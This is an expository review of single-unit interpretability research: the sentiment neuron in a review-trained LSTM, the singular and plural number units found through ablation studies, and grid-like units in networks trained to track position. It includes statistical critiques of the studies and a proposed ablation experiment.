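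## The sentiment neuron: readable, influential and largely redundant

The sentiment neuron is a single unit whose value rises or falls with the tone of a product review. Researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any of Karpathy's cells. They have measured how well it predicts sentiment, held it at a fixed value while the network generated text, and trained classifiers without it. One group concluded that it contains nearly all of the network's information about sentiment, and another concluded that a classifier works almost as well without it. Their measurements are compatible because many other units contain much of the same information.

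### One unit out of 4,096

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, asked whether a network trained only to predict the next character would also learn something as abstract as sentiment. They wanted a good representation of sentiment, so they trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character also changes how the previous hidden state affects the next one. It had one layer of 4,096 units and took a month to train on four graphics processors.

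To classify a text, they ran it through the network, applied tanh to the final cell states and gave the 4,096 values to a logistic regression classifier. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, this classifier was 91.8 percent accurate, compared with a previous best of 90.2 percent. According to OpenAI's post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it needed only 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920.

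Radford and his co-authors noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, this unit's final values formed two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They inferred that the network represents almost all its information about sentiment "in the very compact form of a single scalar".

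The unit's value changes as the network reads. In OpenAI's examples, words such as "best" and "horrendous" changed it sharply. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it became more negative after "lost" and then moved further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. The paper shows six reviews picked at random from a set of 100 with high contrast, so they probably make the unit look cleaner than it usually is. The 92.30 percent accuracy avoids this bias because it covers the whole test set.

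Radford and colleagues said it was an open question why one unit tracks sentiment so precisely. They suggested that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, and that the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, may favour storing a feature in a single unit. They considered the unit a scaled-up example of what Karpathy had found in cells that track quotations and line position.

### Why an L1 penalty favours a single unit

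The classifier had an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights. It chose its weights w_1 to w_4096 to minimise

average prediction loss + λ(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_4096|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Suppose that unit A is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, while unit B is 0.5 and −0.5. Both identify the sentiment perfectly. If the classifier needs a score of 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, it has several options.

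| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | L2 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

For the same output, the L1 penalty is smallest when the classifier uses only A, so B gets a weight of zero, whereas the L2 penalty is smallest when it uses both. A zero weight under L1 therefore doesn't mean that a unit lacks the information.

Real units are noisy, so combining several can be worth the larger L1 penalty. The documentation for *sentiment discovery*, NVIDIA's code for reproducing the network, reports that an L1 classifier using 107 units was 91.27 percent accurate on SST, while the best single unit was 86.71 percent accurate.

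The penalty led to the unit's discovery but doesn't explain how accurate the unit is, because testing all 4,096 units one at a time would also have found it.

### Holding the unit at a fixed value

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's hidden state at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews, and printed five random samples for each setting. The positive samples included "Best hammock ever!" and the negative ones "A waste of time and money." Three of the five negative samples opened with praise, such as "Great little item." They suggested this might reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

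The samples make it plausible that the unit influences what the network writes, but ten short texts are too little evidence to judge how strong or reliable the effect is. The experiment also had no control, such as clamping other units. The clamp held the unit at 1 or −1 for the whole review, slightly beyond any value an LSTM's hidden unit can reach on its own.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on a much larger scale in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, a study of how easily someone could mass-produce fake reviews with a chosen tone. They took 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and had each language model generate 20 reviews from each. One model was an ordinary multiplicative LSTM, and another had its sentiment unit fixed at 1 or −1. They then used a separate classifier, about 96 percent accurate on real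 reviews, to check whether each generated review had the same sentiment as the original.

| Model | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative LSTM | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| With the sentiment unit clamped | 70.7% | 70.1% |

The standard errors were between 0.7 and 1.3 points, so the 7.5-point gain on Amazon is unlikely to be chance, but the small drop on Yelp could easily be. If clamping fully controlled the tone, the figures should have been close to 96 percent. These results suggest much weaker control than the "direct dial" for sentiment that OpenAI had described. Because the original review already sets a tone, a more revealing test would clamp the unit to the opposite sentiment and count how often the generated text matched the clamped sentiment.

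### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron. They used the weights released by Radford et al. and four review datasets: SST, IMDB, MR (short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes) and CR (customer product reviews). They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. They made their own training and test splits, so their figures differ slightly from the original ones.

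| Units available | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points on every dataset. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, but that is about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000, so it isn't good evidence that the neuron was reducing accuracy.

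The original claim that one unit has almost all the information looks reasonable on IMDB, where the neuron alone was only 0.82 points behind the full classifier. But it looks clearly exaggerated on the three sets of short texts, where the neuron was about 3 points behind. On SST, that gap means 39 percent more errors.

Donnelly and Roegiest then deleted each of the other units, one at a time, training a new classifier each time. The best accuracy on SST, 92.15 percent, came from deleting a unit that was barely better than chance by itself. They took this as a sign that some units hinder the classifier. But this was the best of 4,096 attempts, and it classified only about seven more sentences correctly than the full classifier, so the improvement could be due to chance and selection. Deleting several of these apparently harmful units together brought no substantial improvement, which supports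 that explanation.

The sentiment neuron was unusual in this network but not unique. Classifiers trained on each unit alone showed that some other units rivalled it, while many predicted sentiment poorly.

In another test, they drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. On SST, most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Few of the random sets can have included the sentiment neuron, since a set of 100 has a 2.4 percent chance of containing any particular unit.

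This comparison shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the network, but not that a typical unit is anything like the sentiment neuron, because 100 weak predictors can be very accurate together. Suppose that each unit has a slightly higher average for positive reviews than for negative ones, with independent, normally distributed noise. Adding up 100 such units multiplies the difference between the averages by 100 but the noise only by 10. To match the sentiment neuron's 88.5 percent together, each unit would need to be only about 55 percent accurate. Real units have correlated errors, so each would have to be more accurate than this.

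### One word at the end

All these classifiers used the network's state at the end of a text. Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that this gave the last few words too much influence, so they added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example. They compared using the final state with averaging each unit's value over the whole text.

| Test | Final state | Average over the text |
|---|---|---|
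| SST, unaltered | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| SST with "Wonderful" | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| SST with "Terrible" | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB, unaltered | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB with one positive word | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDB with ten positive words | 50.30% | 89.73% |

About half the reviews in each set are positive, so a classifier that called almost everything positive would have an accuracy near 50 percent. A single word was enough to bring accuracy to that level on the short SST sentences. Ten words had the same effect on the IMDB reviews, which are roughly ten times longer.

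The classifiers in this test used all 4,096 units, so the result reflects a weakness of the final state as a whole, and there is no separate figure for the sentiment neuron. The result does fit the original description of the neuron as an estimate of local sentiment. A local estimate may be useful to a language model because the word "Terrible" makes further complaints more likely, whatever the review said before. But the neuron's final value is therefore not necessarily the network's summary of the whole review.

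The classifier also gave large weights to more units with averages than with final states, so whether a single unit seems to dominate depends partly on when the researcher reads the units.

### Training the network again

A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to a conference in 2018, reported a second network trained with the same settings except for how the weights were parameterised. Its best unit, chosen on validation data, reached 92.42 percent on the IMDB test set, slightly above the first network's 92.30 percent. The paper suggested that the sentiment unit is "a convergent representation", one that independent training runs arrive at.

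Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again and also found a strongly predictive neuron, but its values had the opposite sign, high for negative reviews and low for positive ones. According to NVIDIA's documentation for *sentiment discovery*, training sometimes produces a positive sentiment neuron and sometimes a negative one. In an LSTM, reversing the sign of the weights that compute a cell's new value g also reverses the cell's stored and hidden values. If the sign of every weight that reads from the cell is reversed too, the network's predictions stay exactly the same. Nothing in training favours either sign, so both should occur about equally often.

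In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA cut the training time from a month to four hours by using 128 processors. They didn't examine single units, but their networks that predicted reviews better also had more readable information about sentiment. A network that reached 1.11 bits per character (lower is better) supported a classifier with 92.1 percent accuracy on IMDB. Two others, trained with badly chosen learning rates, reached only 1.28 and 1.48 bits, and their accuracies were 77.6 and 67.3 percent. This supports the idea that sentiment is useful for predicting text, although a bad learning rate probably harms everything a network learns.

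These reproductions make a sentiment unit much better established than, say, the word unit. But they all used the same kind of network with 4,096 units and the same corpus of Amazon reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest call the neuron an artefact of the architecture, but since nobody varied the corpus, the cause could equally be the text. Whether a product review is favourable affects a large share of its words, which isn't true of a novel or an encyclopedia article. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on books to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

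### What the two sides established

The original inference did not rule out redundancy. The sentiment neuron alone reached 92.30 percent and all the units together reached 92.88 percent, so the other 4,095 added little. They would add little whether they contained no information about sentiment or duplicated everything the neuron provided. Distinguishing these cases requires a test without the neuron. When Donnelly and Roegiest ran one, the other units reached 91.77 percent on IMDB.

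Donnelly and Roegiest overstate their case too. They conclude that the neuron doesn't contain "all or most of the knowledge needed for sentiment detection", yet in their own results the neuron alone was 91.46 percent accurate on IMDB. They also present the sentiment information in other units as contradicting Radford and colleagues, but it does so only if "represented in a single scalar" means "represented nowhere else", which the original paper doesn't state. The neuron is redundant on IMDB because a classifier does almost as well using only that neuron as using all the units, and removing it barely reduces accuracy.

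Neither result shows how the language model itself uses the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input only after the network had finished reading the text. During reading, the neuron was intact, and its hidden value helped set the gates of the other units at every character. Some of those units may have got their information about sentiment from the neuron. For example, a unit that copied the neuron's value at every full stop would be a good substitute for it in the classifier, but would copy only zeros if the neuron were fixed at zero from the start.

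Clamping the neuron changes the running network, so it is better evidence that the neuron has some causal importance. But it can't show that the neuron is necessary, since other units may compensate for its loss.

### The experiment that would decide

The missing experiment is to remove the neuron while the network reads, and then measure the network's own predictions. One could run a positive and a negative review through it, add the words "Overall, it is" to both, and calculate

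D = ln(p(great) / p(awful)) after the positive review − ln(p(great) / p(awful)) after the negative review

Here p(great) is the probability that the network writes "great" next, which is the product of the probabilities of its letters. D measures how much the earlier sentiment affects the choice of word. The experimenter would repeat both runs with the neuron's hidden state fixed at the same value throughout. If D fell from 3 to 0.3, the network would depend on the neuron for most of this effect. If D only fell to 2.9, other units would be enough to produce nearly all of it.

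The experiment would need the same controls as any other ablation and should also remove the neuron together with the other units that predict sentiment well. Training a new classifier on the other 4,095 units in the altered runs would show whether those units got their sentiment information from the neuron. If the classifier's accuracy on IMDB stayed near 92 percent, the units must have a source independent of the neuron.

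Chien and colleagues' ablations show that this kind of test is practical in a running LSTM. Nobody appears to have published one for the sentiment neuron, even though the network's weights are freely available.

Researchers have run comparable tests in transformers on directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent on SST examples it had originally classified correctly, while removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 percent. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a far smaller effect when they removed a set of emotion directions from two Qwen2.5 models. This lowered accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points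 more than equally large random changes did.

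## Grammatical number units: when single units do matter

To study grammatical number, researchers removed the 1,300 units of an LSTM one at a time and measured the network's own predictions after each removal. Two units were essential for the hardest sentences. This is the strongest evidence that a recurrent language model can depend on single units. Nobody appears to have removed the sentiment neuron from a running network.

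### The agreement task

A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". Other nouns can come between the two. In "the boys near the car greet", the verb is plural to match "boys", although the nearest noun, "car", is singular. People sometimes get such sentences wrong, for example by following "the keys to the cabinet" with "is".

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used subject-verb agreement to test whether LSTMs learn sentence structure. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a model that sees only a fixed number of preceding words can't capture the rule. A recurrent network can in principle keep the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) in its state until the verb.

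The test compares the probabilities the network assigns to "greet" and "greets" as the next word after "the boys near the car". The network is right if the correct form is more probable, and guessing would be right half the time. The test needs no separate classifier, so it measures the network's own predictions.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues applied this test in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They used a word-level LSTM with 1,300 units that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. Chien and colleagues later used the same network for their ablations. Most of the test sentences came from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

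### Removing each unit in turn

The researchers set units to zero one at a time and repeated all the tests for each. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
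| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |

Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural and unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. The effects recurred when they added an adverb before the verb. In sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb, such as "the boys near the car kindly greet", removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 63.7 percent. When the subject was singular and the noun after it plural, removing the singular unit lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 54.0 percent.

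They also used natural sentences collected by Linzen and his co-authors. Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy on these from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect. The set mixes many kinds of sentence, and most of them may not need the singular unit. A researcher who tested only natural sentences would have missed the singular unit's role, much as one who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the role of the bed unit in the image network.

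### Could the search explain the drop?

With 1,300 units to try, some removals will appear harmful by chance. Suppose that removing a unit left the true accuracy at 92 percent and only changed some answers at random. At most 16 percent of the answers could then change, because the 8 percent that were wrong could become right and an equal number of right answers could become wrong. Over 600 sentences, the change in measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most

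√(0.16 / 600) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The argument that bounded the largest chance correlation also applies here. The largest drop among 1,300 useless units should average at most √(2 ln 1,300) ≈ 3.8 standard deviations, or 6 points. The plural unit's drop was 44 points, or 27 standard deviations. For the singular unit, the bound is 8 points and the actual drop was 33.

This treats the 600 sentences as independent, but the templates drew on only 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 10 nouns for locations, 15 verbs and 5 prepositions. In the extreme case where only the verb mattered, the 600 sentences would count as only 15 independent ones, and the bound for the plural unit would rise to about 39 points. The plural unit's drop of 44 points would still exceed that bound, but the singular unit's drop would fall short of its own bound of about 50 points. That case is very unlikely,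 and the behaviour of both units within a sentence gives separate evidence of what they do.

### How the gates store number

Karpathy found his cells by looking at their activity. Lakretz and colleagues instead found units 776 and 988 because removing them caused damage, and only then examined what the units did, so they did not select the units for having a readable pattern.

Both units turned out to be readable. The table shows an idealised version of the plural unit as the network processes "the boys near the car", using the same notation as for the quotation cell.

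| Word just read | f | i | g | c_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 |
| car | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 |

The unit stores the number of "boys" for the next three words, while the closed input gate blocks the number of "car". When the network predicts the verb, the output gate opens and the hidden value is tanh(−1), or −0.76. The unit's weights to plural verbs are negative, so multiplying them by this negative value raises the scores of plural verbs such as "greet".

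The real units followed this pattern closely, with the singular unit responding to singular subjects instead. Other units, chosen arbitrarily for comparison, had no such separation between their weights to singular and plural verbs.

Unlike in the ideal case, the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject, perhaps because compound nouns such as "boy scouts" take their number from the second noun. The partly open gate may also explain why the singular unit's stored value was below −1 by the time of the verb. Since g never goes below −1, the unit must have built up that value over at least two steps.

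### The unit that controls the gates

For this to work, the gates have to keep the same settings until the verb arrives, however many words that takes. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a linear model on all the hidden values to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. They sampled the words so that this number did not just reflect position in the sentence. The model explained 85 percent of the variation in test data, and a few units had unusually large weights in it.

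The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rose between the subject and its verb and dropped abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb separated them. Its connections to the number units were also exceptionally strong compared with those of other units.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

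These figures are in standard deviations from the average weight. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which are the settings in the table for "near the car". When it becomes negative at the end of the dependency, both effects reverse and the number units can store a new value. The two number units also inhibit each other, which should help prevent both from being active at once.

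The evidence for this controlling role is weaker than the evidence for the number units. The weights show that unit 1150 can influence the gates, but when the researchers removed each unit in turn in the original search, only 776 and 988 had exceptional effects. Other units must therefore help to control the gates when unit 1150 is removed.

Removing all the syntax units together harmed agreement more than removing random sets of the same size. The difference was significant when a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb (p < 0.001, compared with 1,000 random sets) and borderline when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb (p = 0.052). Apart from unit 1150, the syntax units had no behaviour that was easy to interpret and no clear interactions with the number units. Most of them therefore remain unexplained, even though this mechanism is unusually well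 understood.

### Number in the rest of the network

Removing any single unit, including either number unit, made little difference on easy sentences such as "the boys greet" or "the boys most probably greet". Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units also carried information about number.

To check, they left out units 776 and 988 and trained a classifier to read the subject's number from the other units' activity at the subject. They then tested it at each later word. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. A score of 1 means the classifier is always right, 0.5 means it is guessing and 0 means it is always wrong. The score stayed fairly high for several words, then fell to zero around the second noun. By then the other units had switched to the number of "car", so the classifier was wrong about "boys". Units 776 and 988 kept the subject's number throughout.

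Ten other units in the second layer also had separate weights for singular and plural verbs. These short-range units tracked the number of the most recent noun. Removing the ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing a random set of ten did (1,000 sets tested, p < 0.01), although the paper doesn't report how much more. The researchers chose these units partly for their weights to verbs, so a comparison with random units that had equally large weights would have been stricter.

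The network therefore encodes grammatical number in two ways. Several units carry it over short distances, and none of them is essential. When a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, the network depends on one unit for plural subjects and another for singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that these two units almost always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. They suggest that the short-range units had interfered.

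### Twenty Italian networks

The 2019 paper mentions that its key findings also held in versions of the English network trained from other random starting weights. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) ran a fuller test in Italian, where plural verbs, unlike those in English, differ in form from the infinitive. They used an Italian network from Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights.

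Unlike in English, no single removal reduced any of these networks to chance accuracy. Removing unit 815, the most important unit in the original Italian network, lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 percent for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, but only from 98 to 95 percent in the reverse case. Even the 3-point drop was 30 standard deviations from the average effect of removing a unit, because most removals changed almost nothing.

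The researchers then ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy, and removed the top ones together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing fewer than four units reduced every network's accuracy to chance, and removing two reduced the average to chance. Accuracy for singular subjects remained higher.

With more removals, average accuracy on the plural subjects kept falling, to around 10 percent, because the networks chose the singular verb by default. A network that had lost all information about number and always chose the singular would score 0 percent on plural subjects and 100 percent on singular ones, rather than performing at chance on both. The continuing decline after the second removal suggests that further units still carried some information about the plural.

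The English results show a similar asymmetry. When both nouns were plural, removing the plural unit still lowered accuracy by 21 points, but when both were singular, removing the singular unit had little effect. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the English network's scores into contributions from each preceding word. Support for a plural verb came mainly from the plural noun, while a singular verb also got strong support from words that have no number. The singular unit may matter mainly when a plural noun intervenes and the short-range units favour the wrong verb.

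The singular is also a default in some transformers. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, made Pythia-70m produce singular verbs by removing sparse-autoencoder features for the plural. Removing features for the singular had less effect. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

In 19 of the 20 Italian networks, the gates behaved as they do in English. In seven of these, the most important unit stored both singular and plural, using opposite signs, as unit 815 does. The others had a unit that responded only to the plural. Different training runs therefore produced the same way of storing number, but not always the same division between units.

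The researchers got a similar result for gender, using Italian sentences in which an adjective has to match its subject despite a noun of the other gender between them. After they removed three units, average accuracy was 56 percent for masculine subjects and 52 percent for feminine ones. Both figures are close to the chance level of 50 percent, and the networks had no default gender, so here the low accuracy does suggest that little usable information was left.

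### A prediction about nested sentences

If so few units carry number over long distances, the network should struggle when it has to remember two subjects at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it has to remember the number of "boy" until "knows" and the number of "farmer" until "watches". The long-range number units are already storing the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives, and the short-range units switch to plural at "fathers". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb, "watches".

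In tests on 4,096 sentences of each type, the intact Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, because it usually made that verb agree with the outer subject. It made almost no errors when one dependency ended before the next began.

The description of a few units predicted which sentences an unaltered network would get wrong, which is the kind of test Leavitt and Morcos recommend. This also makes it less likely that the ablation results came merely from putting unnatural values into the network. The researchers gave similar sentences to 61 Italian students, who also made more errors on the inner verb but still performed slightly above chance.

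### Searching for sets of units

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, tried to overcome two limits of the original search, which removed units one at a time and always set them to zero. They let an optimiser choose both a set of units and the values to put in their place:

new h = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

The mask m is 1 for each unit to replace and 0 for the rest, and b holds the replacement values. During the search, mask values can fall between 0 and 1 so that gradual adjustments can improve the mask. The goal was to make the network rank the other form of the verb higher while replacing as few units as possible and leaving its other predictions unchanged.

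In the English network, replacing about three units at every word reversed its choice of verb in 99.3 percent of sentences. Over 25 runs, the search found six recurring units, only two of which were already known from 2019.

| Unit | Layer | Share of runs | Found in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | First | 100% | No |
| 498 | First | 100% | No |
| 776 | Second | 100% | Yes |
| 630 | First | 56% | No |
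| 988 | Second | 44% | Yes |
| 224 | First | 32% | No |

Unit 776 appeared in every run, which strongly supports the earlier result. The four new units suggest that the original search was incomplete, though the two methods also measure different things. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units the network needs, whereas De Cao and colleagues looked for a small set that is enough to reverse the network's choice. Unit 988 may still be important even though it was absent from more than half the runs, because the search stops at one effective set and there may be several.

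When they altered the hidden values only at the subject, the search found a different set of units. Replacing five units on average reversed the verb in 88.8 percent of sentences, but the set never included 776 or 988. This makes sense, because changing a number unit's hidden value at one word leaves the number in its cell state. The new units are all in the first layer, and De Cao and colleagues suggest they help set up the memory. A similar search in five networks trained from other starting points replaced 4.7 units on average and worked about equally well.

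They conclude that the selected units have no other discernible role. This goes too far, because they checked for side effects only at other positions in the same short, templated sentences. A unit could easily have another function in ordinary text.

### When one unit carries a property

The English network's two codes for number are a clue to when local codes appear. Both codes represent the same property, so the difference must come from how the network has to use it. In the hard sentences, the network has to store one noun's number for several words despite a conflicting number from another noun.

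A dedicated cell is useful for this because its gates can block the number of "car" while other cells take in the word's other information. Number is also binary, so one cell can store it. Gender in the Italian sentences meets the same conditions. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates encourage local codes for simple features like these, but they didn't test the idea by comparing networks with and without gates.

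Two other studies support the role of interference. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites earlier work in which networks learned local codes when they had to keep several items active at once. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues trained LSTMs on an artificial language with nested subjects and verbs. In the network they examined, removing any single unit did little damage to accuracy on the innermost verb, whose subject was the most recent noun. But in sentences with two or three nested pairs, removing unit 23 reduced accuracy on outer verbs with singular subjects to near or below chance.

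In sentences with three nested subjects, however, unit 23 held the number of all three, and its value varied most with the number needed next. A network can therefore depend heavily on a unit that has no simple description. This network was small, with at most 32 units per layer, so it may have had few units available to store each number separately.

Gates and long storage can't be the whole explanation, because transformers lack an LSTM's gates and cells but can still rely on few neurons for agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control agreement on a standard set of sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller set in pythia-1b, consisting of 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 such neurons and one attention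 head, a component that brings information from earlier words to later ones. Setting these 19 components to the activity they have when the subject has the other grammatical number had 83 percent of the effect of changing the subject itself.

Agreement depended on a more diffuse set of neurons early in training and usually on fewer neurons later, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. How local a code looks may therefore depend on how long the network has trained. Lakretz and colleagues left this question for LSTMs to future work.

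## Grid-like units and selection across training runs

Lakretz and colleagues tested number units in 20 Italian-language networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Researchers can also vary the architecture, the target outputs and other settings, then count how many of the trained networks contain a striking unit. A dispute about networks that track position led to such a count across more than 11,000 networks.

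Animals can keep track of where they are by adding up their own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Grid cells, in the mammalian medial entorhinal cortex, probably play a role in this. As an animal explores, each grid cell fires at many separate places, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Neuroscientists have not settled why the brain uses this pattern. If a network trained only to track its position developed the same lattice, that would suggest the lattice is a natural solution to the problem.

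Two groups reported such networks in 2018. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, described grid-like units and units that responded to borders. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, reported hexagonal patterns. DeepMind (2018), where most of that group worked, announced that these patterns were "strikingly similar" to grid cells in foraging mammals. The designers of earlier models had built the lattice in by hand, whereas these networks seemed to have learned it. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered a mathematical explanation.

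### Which units were grid-like

Cueva and Wei found grid-like patterns in recurrent units, while Banino and colleagues found them in a linear layer that followed the recurrent units. In the second network, an LSTM with 128 units received the simulated animal's velocity and passed its hidden state to the linear layer. This layer had 512 units and no activation function, so each grid-like unit was a weighted sum of LSTM units. The network used the layer to predict the animal's head direction and the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active near one location.

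Dropout silenced a random half of the units in the linear layer at every training step. Without dropout, no grid-like units appeared. One possible reason is that a linear layer has no privileged basis of its own, and dropout creates one by acting on individual units.

With dropout, 129 of the 512 units (25 percent) counted as grid-like, meaning that their activity maps scored above a threshold for resemblance to a hexagonal lattice. Banino and colleagues set the threshold by moving the patches of activity in each map to random places and taking the score that only 5 percent of these shuffled maps exceeded. But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the units scored no higher than smoothed random noise. About as many maps of smoothed noise would therefore have passed the threshold, so the 25 percent figure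 depends heavily on which chance patterns the units are compared with.

Banino and colleagues also retrained the network 100 times with the same settings but different random starting points. Grid-like units appeared every time and made up 23 percent of the layer on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks, including LSTMs, with different activation functions, optimisers, starting points and target outputs. They considered the task learned if a network's position error was below 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

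Most of the networks learned the task, but Schaeffer and colleagues found possible grid-like units in fewer than 10 percent of those that did. Even that figure may be too high, because the criterion was lenient. If each unit in a layer of 1,024 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by accident, about 10 percent of networks would have at least one unit that passed.

The target output, which is the form in which the network has to give its position, made the most difference.

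| Target output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | None |
| Place cells with a simple bump of activity (Gaussian) | Almost never |
| A narrow Gaussian bump minus a wide one | Rarely |
| A "difference of softmaxes", a particular version of the previous shape | Yes, at suitable widths |
| The same, with mixed widths and several locations per cell | None |

Subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one produces a place cell that is active near its location and inhibited in a ring around it. Real place cells have no such ring, vary in width, and often have several locations. The networks in the last row, whose targets were more realistic in width and number of locations, tracked position just as well without any grid cells.

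Small changes in target width also mattered, with grid-like units much less common at 11 or 13 centimetres than at 12. In one sweep of networks trained on differences of Gaussians, only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the networks trained on differences of softmaxes. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 91 percent, and this setting stood out only because it produced the best of more than a thousand runs.

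The overall figure of under 10 percent depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues included, so it is not a base rate for position-tracking networks in general. Another thousand networks with Cartesian targets would have lowered it. They concentrated on settings close to those already known to produce grid cells, which should have raised it. The comparison between targets is more informative than the overall figure.

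### Why the target matters so much

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains much of this pattern. It treats the hidden layer as a compressed code for the target outputs. Let g be one unit's activity at every location, and let P be the matrix of target outputs at those locations. The best g minimises

‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

The first term is the error in reconstructing the targets from this unit alone, and σ(g) penalizes negative activity. If every place cell has the same shape and the cells cover the arena evenly, the first term is smallest when g is a wave, or a mixture of waves, at the spatial frequency k where that shape has the most power. A frequency of zero means uniform activity.

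A one-dimensional example shows how sensitive this is to the shape. The narrow bump has a width (standard deviation) of 1 and an area of 1, and the wide bump is twice as wide.

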